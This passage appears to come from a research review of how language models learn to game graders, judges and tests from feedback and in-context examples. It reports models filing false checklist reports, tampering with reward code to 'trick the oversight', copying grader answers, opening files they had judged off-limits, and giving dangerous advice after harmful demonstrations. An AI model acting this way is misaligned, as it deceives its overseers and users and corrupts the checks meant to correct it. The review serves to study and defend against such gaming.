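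Chen and colleagues then added training cases made by replacing the feedback in existing ones with the result of a wrong test. The counts fell to 119 and 85. Over eight rounds with wrong tests, the share of correct programs from Qwen3 rose from 47.7% to 50.5%, whereas without the added data it had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4%. On a separate set of problems with correct tests, Qwen3's final score was slightly lower with the added data, at 37.4% instead of 38.0%. The researchers think the model had become less likely to accept feedback in general. R1-Distill's score on the same problems rose by about a point, so the drop may not be general.

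### Obeying a judge or outwitting it

One could fairly object that none of this is evasion. To evade a check, a model presumably has to treat it as a check, and the essay writer may have treated the judge as a source of advice. One of GPT-4's essays fits this description well. The judge asked for personal anecdotes, so the writer made one up about a difficult semester at college, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. The essay was for a college application, so its supposed author had presumably not been to college yet. An admissions officer would mind the invention, but the writer was only doing what the judge asked.

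Scores that rise while quality falls do not prove that a model has learned from context to circumvent its judge, because the same pattern can appear when the model knows nothing about the judge. In best-of-*n* selection, a model produces *n* answers and a separate program keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of methods like this, selecting harder on an imperfect score first raises true quality and then inevitably lowers it. The model never sees a score and its weights do not change, so the decline comes from the selection alone.

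A revising model sees its feedback, so it could in principle work out what the judge rewards. One example from the coding experiment hints that models sometimes distinguish this from what is correct. A wrong test required a program to classify zero as a prime number. The model added a special case for zero, with a comment attributing it to the feedback, and described the result as primality under "adjusted rules". It evidently knew that these were not the ordinary rules. But it disclosed the change to anyone reading the program, which suggests that it was not trying to evade oversight.

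Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, tests more directly whether models can recognise a flaw they exploit. He gave five models creative writing tasks and a rubric with a planted line that awarded a perfect score to any text containing a certain irrelevant word. On average, 59% of responses included the word. When he told the models not to game the scoring, about 42% of responses still included it. He then had the models explain why their responses were good under the rubric, and rewrite the rubric. Only 3.2% of the responses written under the new rubrics contained the word. So the models could usually remove the flaw when asked to revise the rubric, but often exploited it when asked only to write. However, they may have included the word simply because they were following the rubric, and may have deleted the planted line just because it looked out of place.

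Better evidence would come from measuring separately what a model believes about its work and what it expects the grader to accept. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, did this with models they trained on programming tasks with flawed tests. They read the models' written reasoning and asked them directly whether a given program was correct, whether the tests would pass it and why. They also looked for the same judgements in the models' internal activations. The models could distinguish being correct from passing the tests before they cheated often, and suppressing the corresponding activations reduced cheating while mostly preserving programming ability. When the researchers fixed some of the flaws, the models switched to exploiting others that still earned reward.

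These models had learned to cheat through training, so the results do not show that a few rounds of feedback produce the same understanding. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same questions after each round of revision. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), in which models reflect on their failed attempts, makes a stronger case for deliberate gaming without training.

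A writer whose scores rise while quality does not may only be obeying its feedback, or it may have worked out its judge's weaknesses. The difference hardly matters to a person who relies on the judge, since a bad essay gets a high mark in both cases, but it matters a great deal for whether the behaviour transfers to a different overseer. If the writer is only obeying its feedback, correcting the feedback corrects the behaviour, and nothing transfers. The habit would end with the conversation unless an agent saved the rewarded shortcut to memory. A writer that had worked out its judge's weaknesses might look for similar ones in the next judge. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to replace the judge partway through, but the essay and coding experiments kept the same source of feedback throughout.

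## Reflection on failed attempts: honest models that learn to game a task

The judge in the essay experiment told the writer what to change. A model that sees only a low score has to work out for itself how to earn a higher one, and *Honesty to Subterfuge* tests whether it will find a dishonest way. McKee-Reid and colleagues used four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview) that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. All four sometimes learned to game a task with no further training and no examples of cheating.

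### Five tasks and a loop

The tasks come from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Carson Denison, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on a series of increasingly serious reward hacks. They found that a model trained on the mild ones could go on to tamper with its own reward, the most serious hack in the series. McKee-Reid and colleagues kept the series almost unchanged but replaced questions about politics with questions about philosophy to comply with OpenAI's rules on fine-tuning.

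| Task | What the user asks for | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | An answer to a philosophical question on which the user has just given an opinion | Agreeing with the user |
| Flattery | A mark out of 5 for some deliberately weak poems, which the user wants to send to a graduate school | A mark of 3 or more |
| Checklist with a note | Confirmation that every item on a list was done before an expensive experiment began, when some were not | Reporting that everything was done |
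| Checklist without a note | The same | The same |
| Reward tampering | The number of training rounds so far, which no file records | Changing the program that calculates the model's reward |

The note in the third task warns that the user will check whether the model has misrepresented the list. The model was responsible for the unfinished items, so reporting them honestly also means admitting a failure.

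In every task but the first, the model could run commands on a simulated computer and was told in its instructions that neither the user nor the system scoring it would see those commands. It was also told that correct, helpful and harmless responses would score highest, but in fact only gaming the task earned a high score.

In each run, the model attempts the task and sees its score. If the score is too low, it receives a prompt to reflect on how it could do better, then tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections still in the context. The run stops when an attempt scores high enough or the attempts run out. McKee-Reid and colleagues call this in-context reinforcement learning, after the training method that uses rewards to adjust a model's weights. Such loops can be benign. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports that models give better answers to ordinary tasks when their context contains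 their earlier responses and a numerical reward for each.

### How much reflection added

The main results are for the checklist without a note. GPT-4o-mini never gamed this task in 10,240 single attempts, but it did in about ten of 512 runs with reflection (2%). GPT-4o gamed it in 0.2% of single attempts and far more often with reflection. The highest rate for any model was 97%. More capable models tended to start gaming after fewer rounds.

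These percentages are cumulative, meaning that a run counts if any attempt in it succeeds. A cumulative rate rises with the number of attempts even if the model learns nothing from them. If a model games a task with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, then

probability of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If reflection had no effect, a model that cheats 10% of the time would still cheat at least once in 65% of runs of ten attempts. Comparing that 65% with the 10% for a single attempt would make reflection appear to have a large effect. The right comparison is with the same number of independent attempts.

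The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its appendix has most of the numbers needed. In the experiments on the other tasks, GPT-4o-mini had up to ten attempts per run and GPT-4o up to five, so the table below gives both.

| Model | Gamed the checklist in single attempts | Expected in 5 independent attempts | Expected in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 10,240 | under 0.15% | under 0.3% |
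| GPT-4o | 0.2% of 1,024 | 1% | 2% |
| o1-mini | 1.1% of 256 | 5% | 11% |
| o1-preview | no figure | unknown | unknown |

The limits for GPT-4o-mini assume a true rate of 0.03% per attempt, roughly the highest compatible with no successes in 10,240. Its 2% with reflection is well above these limits, so repetition can't explain the result. Repetition isn't a plausible explanation for the 97% either. To reach that rate, a model would need to game the task on about 30% of attempts if it had ten independent attempts, or about 50% if it had five. If the 97% belongs to o1-preview, per-attempt rates this high can't be ruled out directly, but o1-preview would have to be very different from o1-mini.

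So something in the loop matters, but it is less clear which part, because the loop adds a score, a request to reflect and a record of earlier attempts all at once. McKee-Reid and colleagues did not run the loop with random scores, or with a request to reflect and no score. Either run would show whether the models were using the score or just trying something different because they had been asked again.

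### Tampering with the reward

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned through reflection to game each of the first four tasks. GPT-4o did not tamper with its reward in 128 runs, nor did GPT-4o-mini in 512, though the true rates could be as high as about 2% and 0.6%. The researchers did not try reflection on the reward-tampering task with the two o1 models, so the negative result comes only from the two weaker models.

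Reflecting on failed attempts may help a model more when a low score suggests what to try next. The checklist question has two possible answers, so a model that gets a low score for one has an obvious alternative. In the tampering task, no answer to the user's question scores well. The model has to notice that it can edit a program the user never mentioned, and a low score gives no hint of that.

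Tampering did appear in a separate experiment, but that one changed the model's weights. McKee-Reid and colleagues took GPT-4o-mini through the first four tasks in order, fine-tuning it on the high-scoring attempts from each task before moving to the next. In one version the model had a single attempt at each problem, and in the other it had up to five with reflection. Both versions were allowed to generate the same amount of text. The fine-tuned models were then tested on tasks they had not yet been fine-tuned on, with single attempts and no reflection.

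Only the reflection version produced tampering, and it did so rarely, in two of its three runs. In one case the model wrote in its private reasoning that changing the function would "trick the oversight". The comparison between the two versions is weaker than it looks, because two of the three single-attempt runs and one of the three reflection runs stopped early after yielding too few successful examples to train on. Among the runs that completed the series, tampering appeared in both reflection runs and not in the one single-attempt run.

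The experiment is therefore weak evidence about training and no evidence that reflection alone leads to tampering. But it suggests how reflection and training could combine. If reflection helps a model find dishonest ways to score well, and a developer then trains the model on its best-scoring work, the training could make the model habitually use a dishonest method that it had previously found only rarely and within a single context.

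### Gaming, confusion or compliance

An obvious objection to the checklist task is that an honest model could never succeed. Each time it reported the truth, it got a low score and a request to improve. It had also been told that correct answers score highly, so it had some reason to conclude that its answer was wrong. A person whose supervisor kept rejecting a true report might also wonder whether they had misread the list.

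This probably accounts for some of the gaming, but I would be surprised if it accounted for all of it.

In 98% of its runs, GPT-4o-mini never made a false report despite repeated low scores, so a model does not automatically switch to the other answer when its first is rejected. In one transcript from the paper, GPT-4o-mini reports honestly at first, forms a plan to deceive the user after one reflection, and then lies. However, the researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, and they had already fine-tuned that copy of the model on the sycophancy and flattery tasks.

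Other transcripts look more like confusion. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning is often less coherently deceptive than in their examples. Some models tried to complete the unfinished items themselves, although the task says it is too late for that. If a model does this and then reports the list as complete, the report is false, but the model may not have meant to deceive. The paper doesn't count such cases.

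The paper also gives two definitions of success. One caption says the model had to edit the checklist to hide the missing work, but according to the appendix a false report was enough. The researchers tracked editing separately, as a sign of whether the user would have caught the lie, and reported those results only for the fine-tuned models. The 97% is therefore a rate of false reporting. It doesn't show how often a model also edited the checklist, which would be closer to evading oversight.

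Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested feedback on somewhat newer models, again with tasks that models could pass only by cheating. They altered the tests for programming problems to contradict the instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions and stop if they found a faulty test. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on each failure, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. The extra attempts alone might explain this small increase. But these models could read the tests from the start, so they had much less to learn from feedback than the models with the checklist.

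Letting the models end the task by flagging it for a human made more difference. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. McKee-Reid and colleagues' loop had no such option, since an honest report only led to another request to improve. Some of the gaming they observed might have disappeared if the models had been able to end the task by saying that it could not be done.

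A fairer test would let models succeed honestly. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, in one continuous context, with the answer hidden in a file they could find. The models often won honestly. Three sometimes read the hidden answer, often for the first time only after several games, and two others never did. Roth and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the models needed experience to discover the exploit. The problem of cumulative rates applies here too, because each game gives a model another chance to find the file. Even if that chance stayed the same from game to game, the model would often first find the file late. Running separate games without shared memory would have settled whether experience made the difference.

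### Newer models without the loop

The models of 2024 almost never gamed the checklist on a first attempt, so the effect of reflection was easy to see. Later models game some tasks without reflecting on failed attempts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave thirteen models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The models could do all of these honestly, and they had no retries. Even so, an o3 agent copied answers from one of the grader's files, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up the results of an evaluation it had not run.

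| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder versions took more work to complete honestly but offered the same shortcuts, and the rate rose for all thirteen models. Small differences in these figures mean little, because Thaman reports rates as low as 0.4% within a single family of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with ten instances of six steps each. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large for this discrepancy to matter.

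Difficulty does not always have this effect. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier problems than on those of harder ones, perhaps because a model has to understand a large program before it can change it to pass a contradictory test.

Training seems to explain much of the variation between models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, which gamed only 0.6% of the standard tasks. The main difference is that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, although the two models' post-training differed in other ways too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming became more common in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its original rate. A model trained this way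 may therefore already tend to game a task on its first attempt, whereas GPT-4o-mini had to discover gaming by chance.

Thaman's models are no longer the newest. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent agents on difficult tasks with a planted clue to an easier, dishonest route. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. These scores can't be compared directly with Thaman's figures, because Thaman used different tasks and planted no clues, but they show that many current agents cheat without prior rounds of reflection.

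One of the CheatBench transcripts nevertheless resembles the checklist experiment. An automatic checker rejected seven of Claude Opus 5's protein designs in a test of its abilities. The model then searched for a colleague's designs, wrote that it should not look at them because using them would misrepresent what it could do, and opened the file in its next action. The rejections may have pushed it towards cheating, but a single transcript can't establish that, since nobody knows what it would have done if the checker had accepted the first design.

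Newer models do not always game tasks more than older ones. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined agents' passing solutions on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. They confirmed reward hacking on 2% of the tasks compared for GPT-5.1 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on none for GPT-6 Astra. For Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. The improvement may be confined to programming. In Phan and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra also had a 0% cheating rate on software engineering, but it cheated in 90% of attempts at mathematical research and in every attempt at a set of tedious calculations.

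For any model, a low rate of gaming on first attempts also offers limited reassurance, because gaming can appear after feedback. GPT-4o-mini never gamed the checklist in 10,240 single attempts, but it did when given up to ten rounds of feedback. A developer who tests a model only on single attempts and then deploys it as an agent that retries until it passes hasn't tested it the way people will use it.

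### Finding the strategy without an example

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the context with examples of the behaviour they want, whereas each new attempt in the checklist experiment followed a series of the model's own failed attempts. An attempt failed if it did not report the checklist as complete, so a model that merely imitated its context would have kept failing in the same way. The model instead started reporting the list as complete, which is the best reason to describe the result as discovery.

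Reflecting on failed attempts gave the models evidence that the grader would not accept a truthful report, and some concluded that it might accept a false one. Any of them could already have written a false report if a user had asked for one, so the change was in their propensity to lie rather than their capability.

Discovery also calls for different defences. A filter that removes bad examples from the context would have nothing to remove until the model wrote down a dishonest plan. Developers can instead correct the grader, give the model an honest way to stop, or withhold the feedback. When Zhong and colleagues withheld feedback by hiding the tests from their agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary versions of the problems. Thaman tightened controls on the environment with measures such as stricter checks and less access to the grader's files.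 This cut the average rate of gaming from 6.5% to 0.8% and left success on the tasks almost unchanged.

It is still unknown whether a strategy found this way carries over to other tasks. McKee-Reid and colleagues tested each task separately and ended every run at its first success, so no model faced a new task with a rewarded lie still in its context. The fine-tuning experiment did test for transfer, but only in models already trained on the lies. A simple, direct test would leave a successful run in the context, give the model the next task in the series, and compare it with a model whose context holds an equally long run of honest work that scored well.

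## Narrow bad examples and broad bad behaviour

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of bad behaviour spreading from one subject to others. The term means broad bad behaviour that follows exposure to bad behaviour in one narrow domain. For example, a model that has seen reckless financial advice may then tell a beginner that diving alone is safe, or claim that people exist to serve machines.

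### From fine-tuning to context

Betley, Tan and colleagues came across the effect by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, meaning programs with flaws an attacker could exploit. When they asked the resulting model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the training set had 6,000 examples and that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone could not have caused it.

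Other narrow training data has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set of bad advice produced more broad misalignment than insecure code did.

Betley and colleagues also tried to produce the effect without fine-tuning, by putting up to 256 examples of insecure code in GPT-4o's context. They found no emergent misalignment and concluded that either in-context examples do not cause it or more than 256 are needed.

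The choice of code now looks like a large part of the reason. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave four newer models from Google and Alibaba 64 examples of insecure code in the prompt and also found no misaligned answers. The same number of examples of bad advice produced misaligned answers in three of the four. Code in the context tends to produce more code, and Qwen3 Max, one of the models, answered a request for help with a hangover by writing a program. Format matters in fine-tuning too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept the content of the training data but changed its format, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

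In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) suggests that GPT-4o was also too weak to show the effect. He put five numbers with extremist associations in the context and then asked for a list of guests for an imaginary dinner party. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more sinister historical figures than it did with no numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 shifted less, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did not shift. But choosing sinister dinner guests is much less serious than giving harmful advice. Lucky numbers also made Sonnet's lists more sinister, so the extremist associations cannot be the whole cause.

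### Sixteen examples and an unrelated question

Afonin and colleagues tested eleven models from Google, xAI, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Each context held 16 innocent questions with harmful answers, all from one domain (medicine, personal finance or extreme sports). The model then answered one of 48 open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or whether people should always control AI. The researchers left out any question from the same domain as the examples.

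GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it fitted human values and, separately, on coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on values and at least 50 on coherence, which excluded gibberish.

Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time. The rate was between 9.9% and 12.5% for the three other Gemini models, 6.4% for both Grok models, and at most 1.6% for the Kimi and Qwen models, two of which gave none. Models also gave misaligned answers when the examples were not harmful. In a further experiment, the examples stated common false beliefs, such as that people use only a small part of their brains, and the researchers had removed any that could directly hurt someone. Gemini 3 Pro then gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time, and eight of the nine models tested gave at least some.

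Without examples, the judge flagged a single answer, in which Gemini 3 Pro suggested legal but unfriendly ways to keep a neighbour off a lawn. This is only a baseline rate. Another of the paper's experiments comes closer to a matched control by replacing some of the false answers with true ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 1.1% when two of the 16 answers were false, 1.6% when eight were, 7.9% when twelve were and 24.2% when all were. The layout was the same throughout, so it cannot explain most of the effect.

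The small rates may not be reliable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms, point out that many studies of emergent misalignment, including this one, use about 50 test questions or fewer. When they rescored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different thresholds, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so a difference between 1% for one model and 4% for another means little. Gemini 3 Pro's rate is harder to dismiss, because the same judge flagged almost nothing when the prompts had no examples. Two of the researchers also marked 136 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge agreed with them at least 91% of the time, and nearly all the disagreements were over bad answers that the judge had missed.

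Gemini 3 Pro gave some misaligned answers after just two examples of false beliefs, and gave them more often as the number of examples grew to 32. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. In nine comparisons between models of the same family, the larger model's rate of misaligned answers was clearly higher in five and clearly lower in one.

Reasoning did not help either. With it turned on, Grok 4.1 Fast's rate rose from 1.8% to 4.5% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12.8% to 15.9%, though both increases could be due to chance. This is surprising because longer reasoning usually made the examples ineffective in the many-shot experiments.

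### Safety first or context first

The models' written reasoning suggests why it failed to help. Afonin and colleagues examined 264 pieces of reasoning that led to misaligned answers, and 67% of them mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In one, Gemini 3 Pro was answering a user who planned to dive in the ocean without training. It wrote in its reasoning that a safety warning would break the pattern of incorrect answers, then told the user that nothing bad would happen. In another run with the same question, its reasoning put safety first, and its answer listed the ways the user could die.

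The researchers proposed that models learn two aims in training, to give safe answers and to follow the pattern of their context, and that bad examples make these aims conflict. If so, telling a model which aim to prioritize should change the result. To test this, they used the false beliefs as examples and added a short instruction to the start of the prompt.

| Model | No instruction | Told to put safety first | Told to put context first |
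|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

The results mostly fit the prediction, apart from Grok 4, whose rate did not rise when context came first. But this is a weak test of the proposed conflict, because a model that follows instructions should give safer answers when told to prioritise safety, whatever caused the unsafe ones. The test is better evidence that the examples changed the models' propensity, not their capability. Gemini 3 Pro could still tell a safe answer from a dangerous one, and a short instruction was enough to make its answers safer.

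### Reading harmful text and continuing it

A block of bad examples exposes the model to harmful text and also prompts it to continue the series, because the block ends with an empty space for one more answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* by holding the harmful text fixed and changing how they presented it.

The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers at a time, either as demonstrations or as documents. In the demonstration format, each answer followed the question that had prompted it, and the context ended with an open slot for the model's own answer. In the document format, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult. The researchers repeated this with ten separate sets of answers in each of two domains and asked 64 questions each time.

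With risky financial advice, demonstrations produced misaligned answers 30.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% for documents. With reckless sports advice, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. Demonstrations produced more misaligned answers than documents in all twenty sets of answers. The gap was nearly as large on 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, physical danger, health, crime or people in distress. Human raters who did not know which condition an answer came from found a similar gap. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model with demonstrations advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, while the model with documents suggested learning some of the language and finding a community.

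Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, so the researchers tried intermediate versions with one set of financial answers.

| How the same eight answers appeared | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations in question-and-answer form | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
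| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue their style | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect once a label marked the answers as mistakes or as somebody else's. Asking the model to continue the style had a very large effect, even with documents that had no effect by themselves. Misalignment needed both harmful text and an invitation to continue it. When Liu and colleagues combined the same request with sound advice of the same length on the same subjects, they found no misaligned answers.

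The 37.5% for demonstrations is better evidence of learning from examples alone, because nobody asked the model to imitate anything. The two largest figures do not show such learning, since the request to continue was an instruction.

The effect weakened with many demonstrations, whereas in many-shot jailbreaking it steadily strengthens. The rate was about 40% with two, four or eight financial examples, but fell to 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64, while refusals became more common. The model may be more likely to recognise a long run of reckless answers as suspicious. But the researchers used only one series of examples for this test, so some of the later examples may have been less effective.

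### Assistant and tool histories

A chat model receives its context as a series of messages, each marked as coming from the user, the assistant itself, or a tool such as a search program. Liu and colleagues used these markings to test whether the apparent source of harmful text matters. They presented the same eight harmful answers, in the same order, either as the assistant's earlier replies or as results returned by a tool. They also varied whether the final message asked the model to continue the earlier pattern.

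| Model and domain | Assistant history | Assistant history with request | Tool history | Tool history with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the request wherever the bad answers came from, but Grok followed it only when they appeared to be its own. The difference between the two histories for Grok is large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

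In the columns without a request, a history in which the model seems to have given eight harmful answers had almost no effect. On the same 35 questions, demonstrations typed into a single message produced misaligned answers at least 53% of the time. This may be because the demonstrations ended with a slot to fill, whereas the histories ended with a new message from the user. This difference suggests that a few bad replies earlier in an ordinary conversation are less dangerous than Afonin and colleagues' rates imply, since their examples were also in a single message.

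Developers can use a simple system message to counter the invitation to continue the pattern. Liu and colleagues added one telling Gemini to treat the block of text as untrusted evidence. Without the message, requests to continue the pattern produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. With it, Gemini gave no misaligned answers in any of four conditions, each with 105 answers. The researchers did not try attacks designed to defeat the message.

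Many models showed no gap between demonstrations and documents. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either condition, but that check covered only 32 answers per condition, so a true rate of several per cent could have gone undetected. Grok 4.1 had gaps of 10.9 points with financial advice and 12.5 with false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of about 6 points with false beliefs and almost none with financial advice. Smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Mistral showed no consistent advantage for demonstrations, even with 128 of them, and often refused or became incoherent. The strong results therefore come mostly from Google's Gemini family.

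### Why narrow examples might have broad effects

Even for fine-tuning, the reason narrow data has such broad effects "remains contested", according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for comparing the competing explanations. There are three possible explanations for the in-context effect.

Afonin and colleagues propose a conflict between safety and following the context. This fits the models' written reasoning, in which they weigh a warning against the pattern and sometimes follow the pattern. It does not explain why documents had so little effect, since documents are also part of the context. The explanation has to specify which parts of a context a model follows.

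One explanation is that the model is continuing a role. On this account, it treats the demonstrations as a record of how the answerer behaves and writes the next answer to match, but treats a document only as something the answerer has read. Two fine-tuning studies found parallel effects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training on harmful documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas training on questions and answers made from the same content did. Betley and colleagues used insecure code to fine-tune models that had had no post-training. When the test conversation labelled the speakers as user and assistant, 58.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 5.6% when it labelled them as two users.

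The idea that the model continues a role doesn't explain which behaviour carries over to other subjects. A model shown bad financial advice could give more of it and behave normally otherwise. Persona inference would explain the broader change. On this account, the model treats the examples as evidence about what sort of character is answering, and that character has views on other subjects. This is the Bayesian account of many-shot jailbreaking, with a reckless and a careful character in place of the unsafe and safe patterns. Bigelow and colleagues tested that account on personas.

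Suppose the reckless character answers an unrelated question badly half the time and the careful one never does. If the examples raise the probability of the reckless character from 0.1% to 60%, the rate of bad answers to that question rises from 0.05% to 30%. Bad documents would not change the probability of the reckless character, because a careful assistant is as likely as a reckless one to be given them. True answers among the false ones would be evidence for the careful character, which fits the low rates when half the examples were true.

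The type of falsehood also mattered, which fits this account because a conspiracy theorist is a more recognisable character than someone who makes plain logical errors. Examples stating conspiracy theories gave Gemini 3 Pro a misalignment rate of 32.6%, but examples of logical errors, such as denying that all real numbers are real numbers, gave only 3.1%. If the model were merely continuing a pattern of wrong answers, the logical errors should have produced about as much misalignment.

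The direct evidence for personas comes from fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activations that they associated with a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models. Nadaf identified a similar structure in a smaller model before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, although the model then failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour as well.

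Li and colleagues dispute the persona account. They found that fine-tuned models misbehaved most on questions whose internal representations lay close to the training data, which one would not expect if the models' whole character had changed. Models given eight malicious demonstrations in context showed no such pattern, so the researchers concluded that fine-tuning and persona prompts work differently. The comparison is weaker evidence about in-context learning than it could have been, because the researchers still measured distance from the insecure-code training data. The demonstrations answered general questions, so there was little reason to expect that distance to predict their effects.

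Nobody has yet shown that an internal persona causes the behaviour of a model that has been given examples in context but not trained on them. Liu and colleagues searched the activations of an open-weight OpenAI model for a single direction that would explain their results. They found one that tracked the combination of harmful text and a request to continue, but suppressing it reduced misalignment no more clearly than suppressing unrelated directions did. The explanation with the best experimental support so far is that the model continues a role. Persona inference is compatible with this explanation and is a plausible account of what the model continues.

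The model need not have adopted bad values to behave this way. In one piece of reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the user was testing its ability to endorse misinformation, and it played along. Gupta and colleagues warn that experiments of this kind often fail to separate intention from role-play. A user who followed the diving advice could be harmed in either case, but the distinction affects what to expect from the same model when it has a monitor to avoid.

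### Transfer without evasion

The broad bad advice in these experiments shows a failure of the part of post-training meant to make a model's ordinary answers safe, not evasion of a monitor. The models had no monitor to avoid and no verdict to influence, since the judge scored their answers afterwards, and the harmful advice was in plain view. The models also did not have to get past a trained refusal, as in many-shot jailbreaking, because the test questions were harmless.

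The case does show transfer between subjects, and sometimes to a kind of misconduct that no example contained. Two false statements, one about numbers and one about tinfoil hats, led Gemini 3 Pro to tell a user that humans serve the algorithms. This seems to conflict with Anil and colleagues' finding that harmful examples from one subject did not make a model comply with harmful requests about another. However, both the models and the tasks differed. A harmful request can trigger a refusal by itself, whereas an innocent question gives the model less reason to refuse.

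Transfer to a new overseer is a separate question, and the closest evidence again comes from training. Wang and colleagues report that models trained to reward hack on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. If in-context examples had the same effect, a test of everyday questions would not detect it. Researchers would have to put examples of cheating on coding tasks in the context and then give the model work under a monitor, using honest code of the same length as a control.

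Liu and colleagues' results suggest a further control, which is to present the same cheats as reference material instead of as work to continue. The difference may not be clear for an agent in a team. The agent can consult a file of teammates' code as reference, but the file also shows how others have done the job the agent is about to do, and each entry may be marked as accepted or rejected.

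## One accepted cheat in a team's shared record

Vaid gave coding agents a rule against cheating, a test that no correct program could pass, and a file showing how their teammates had handled the same problem. When the file included a cheat marked as accepted, agents from most of the models tested became far more likely to cheat, although their weights were fixed and nobody had asked them to cheat.

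### A test that no correct program can pass

The problems come from ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues' set of programming problems with altered tests. In nearly all of Vaid's experiments, the alteration was one wrong expected answer. For example, if the task is to count the even numbers in a range, the expected answer in one test might be six for the range from 1 to 10, which contains five, so every correct program fails that test.

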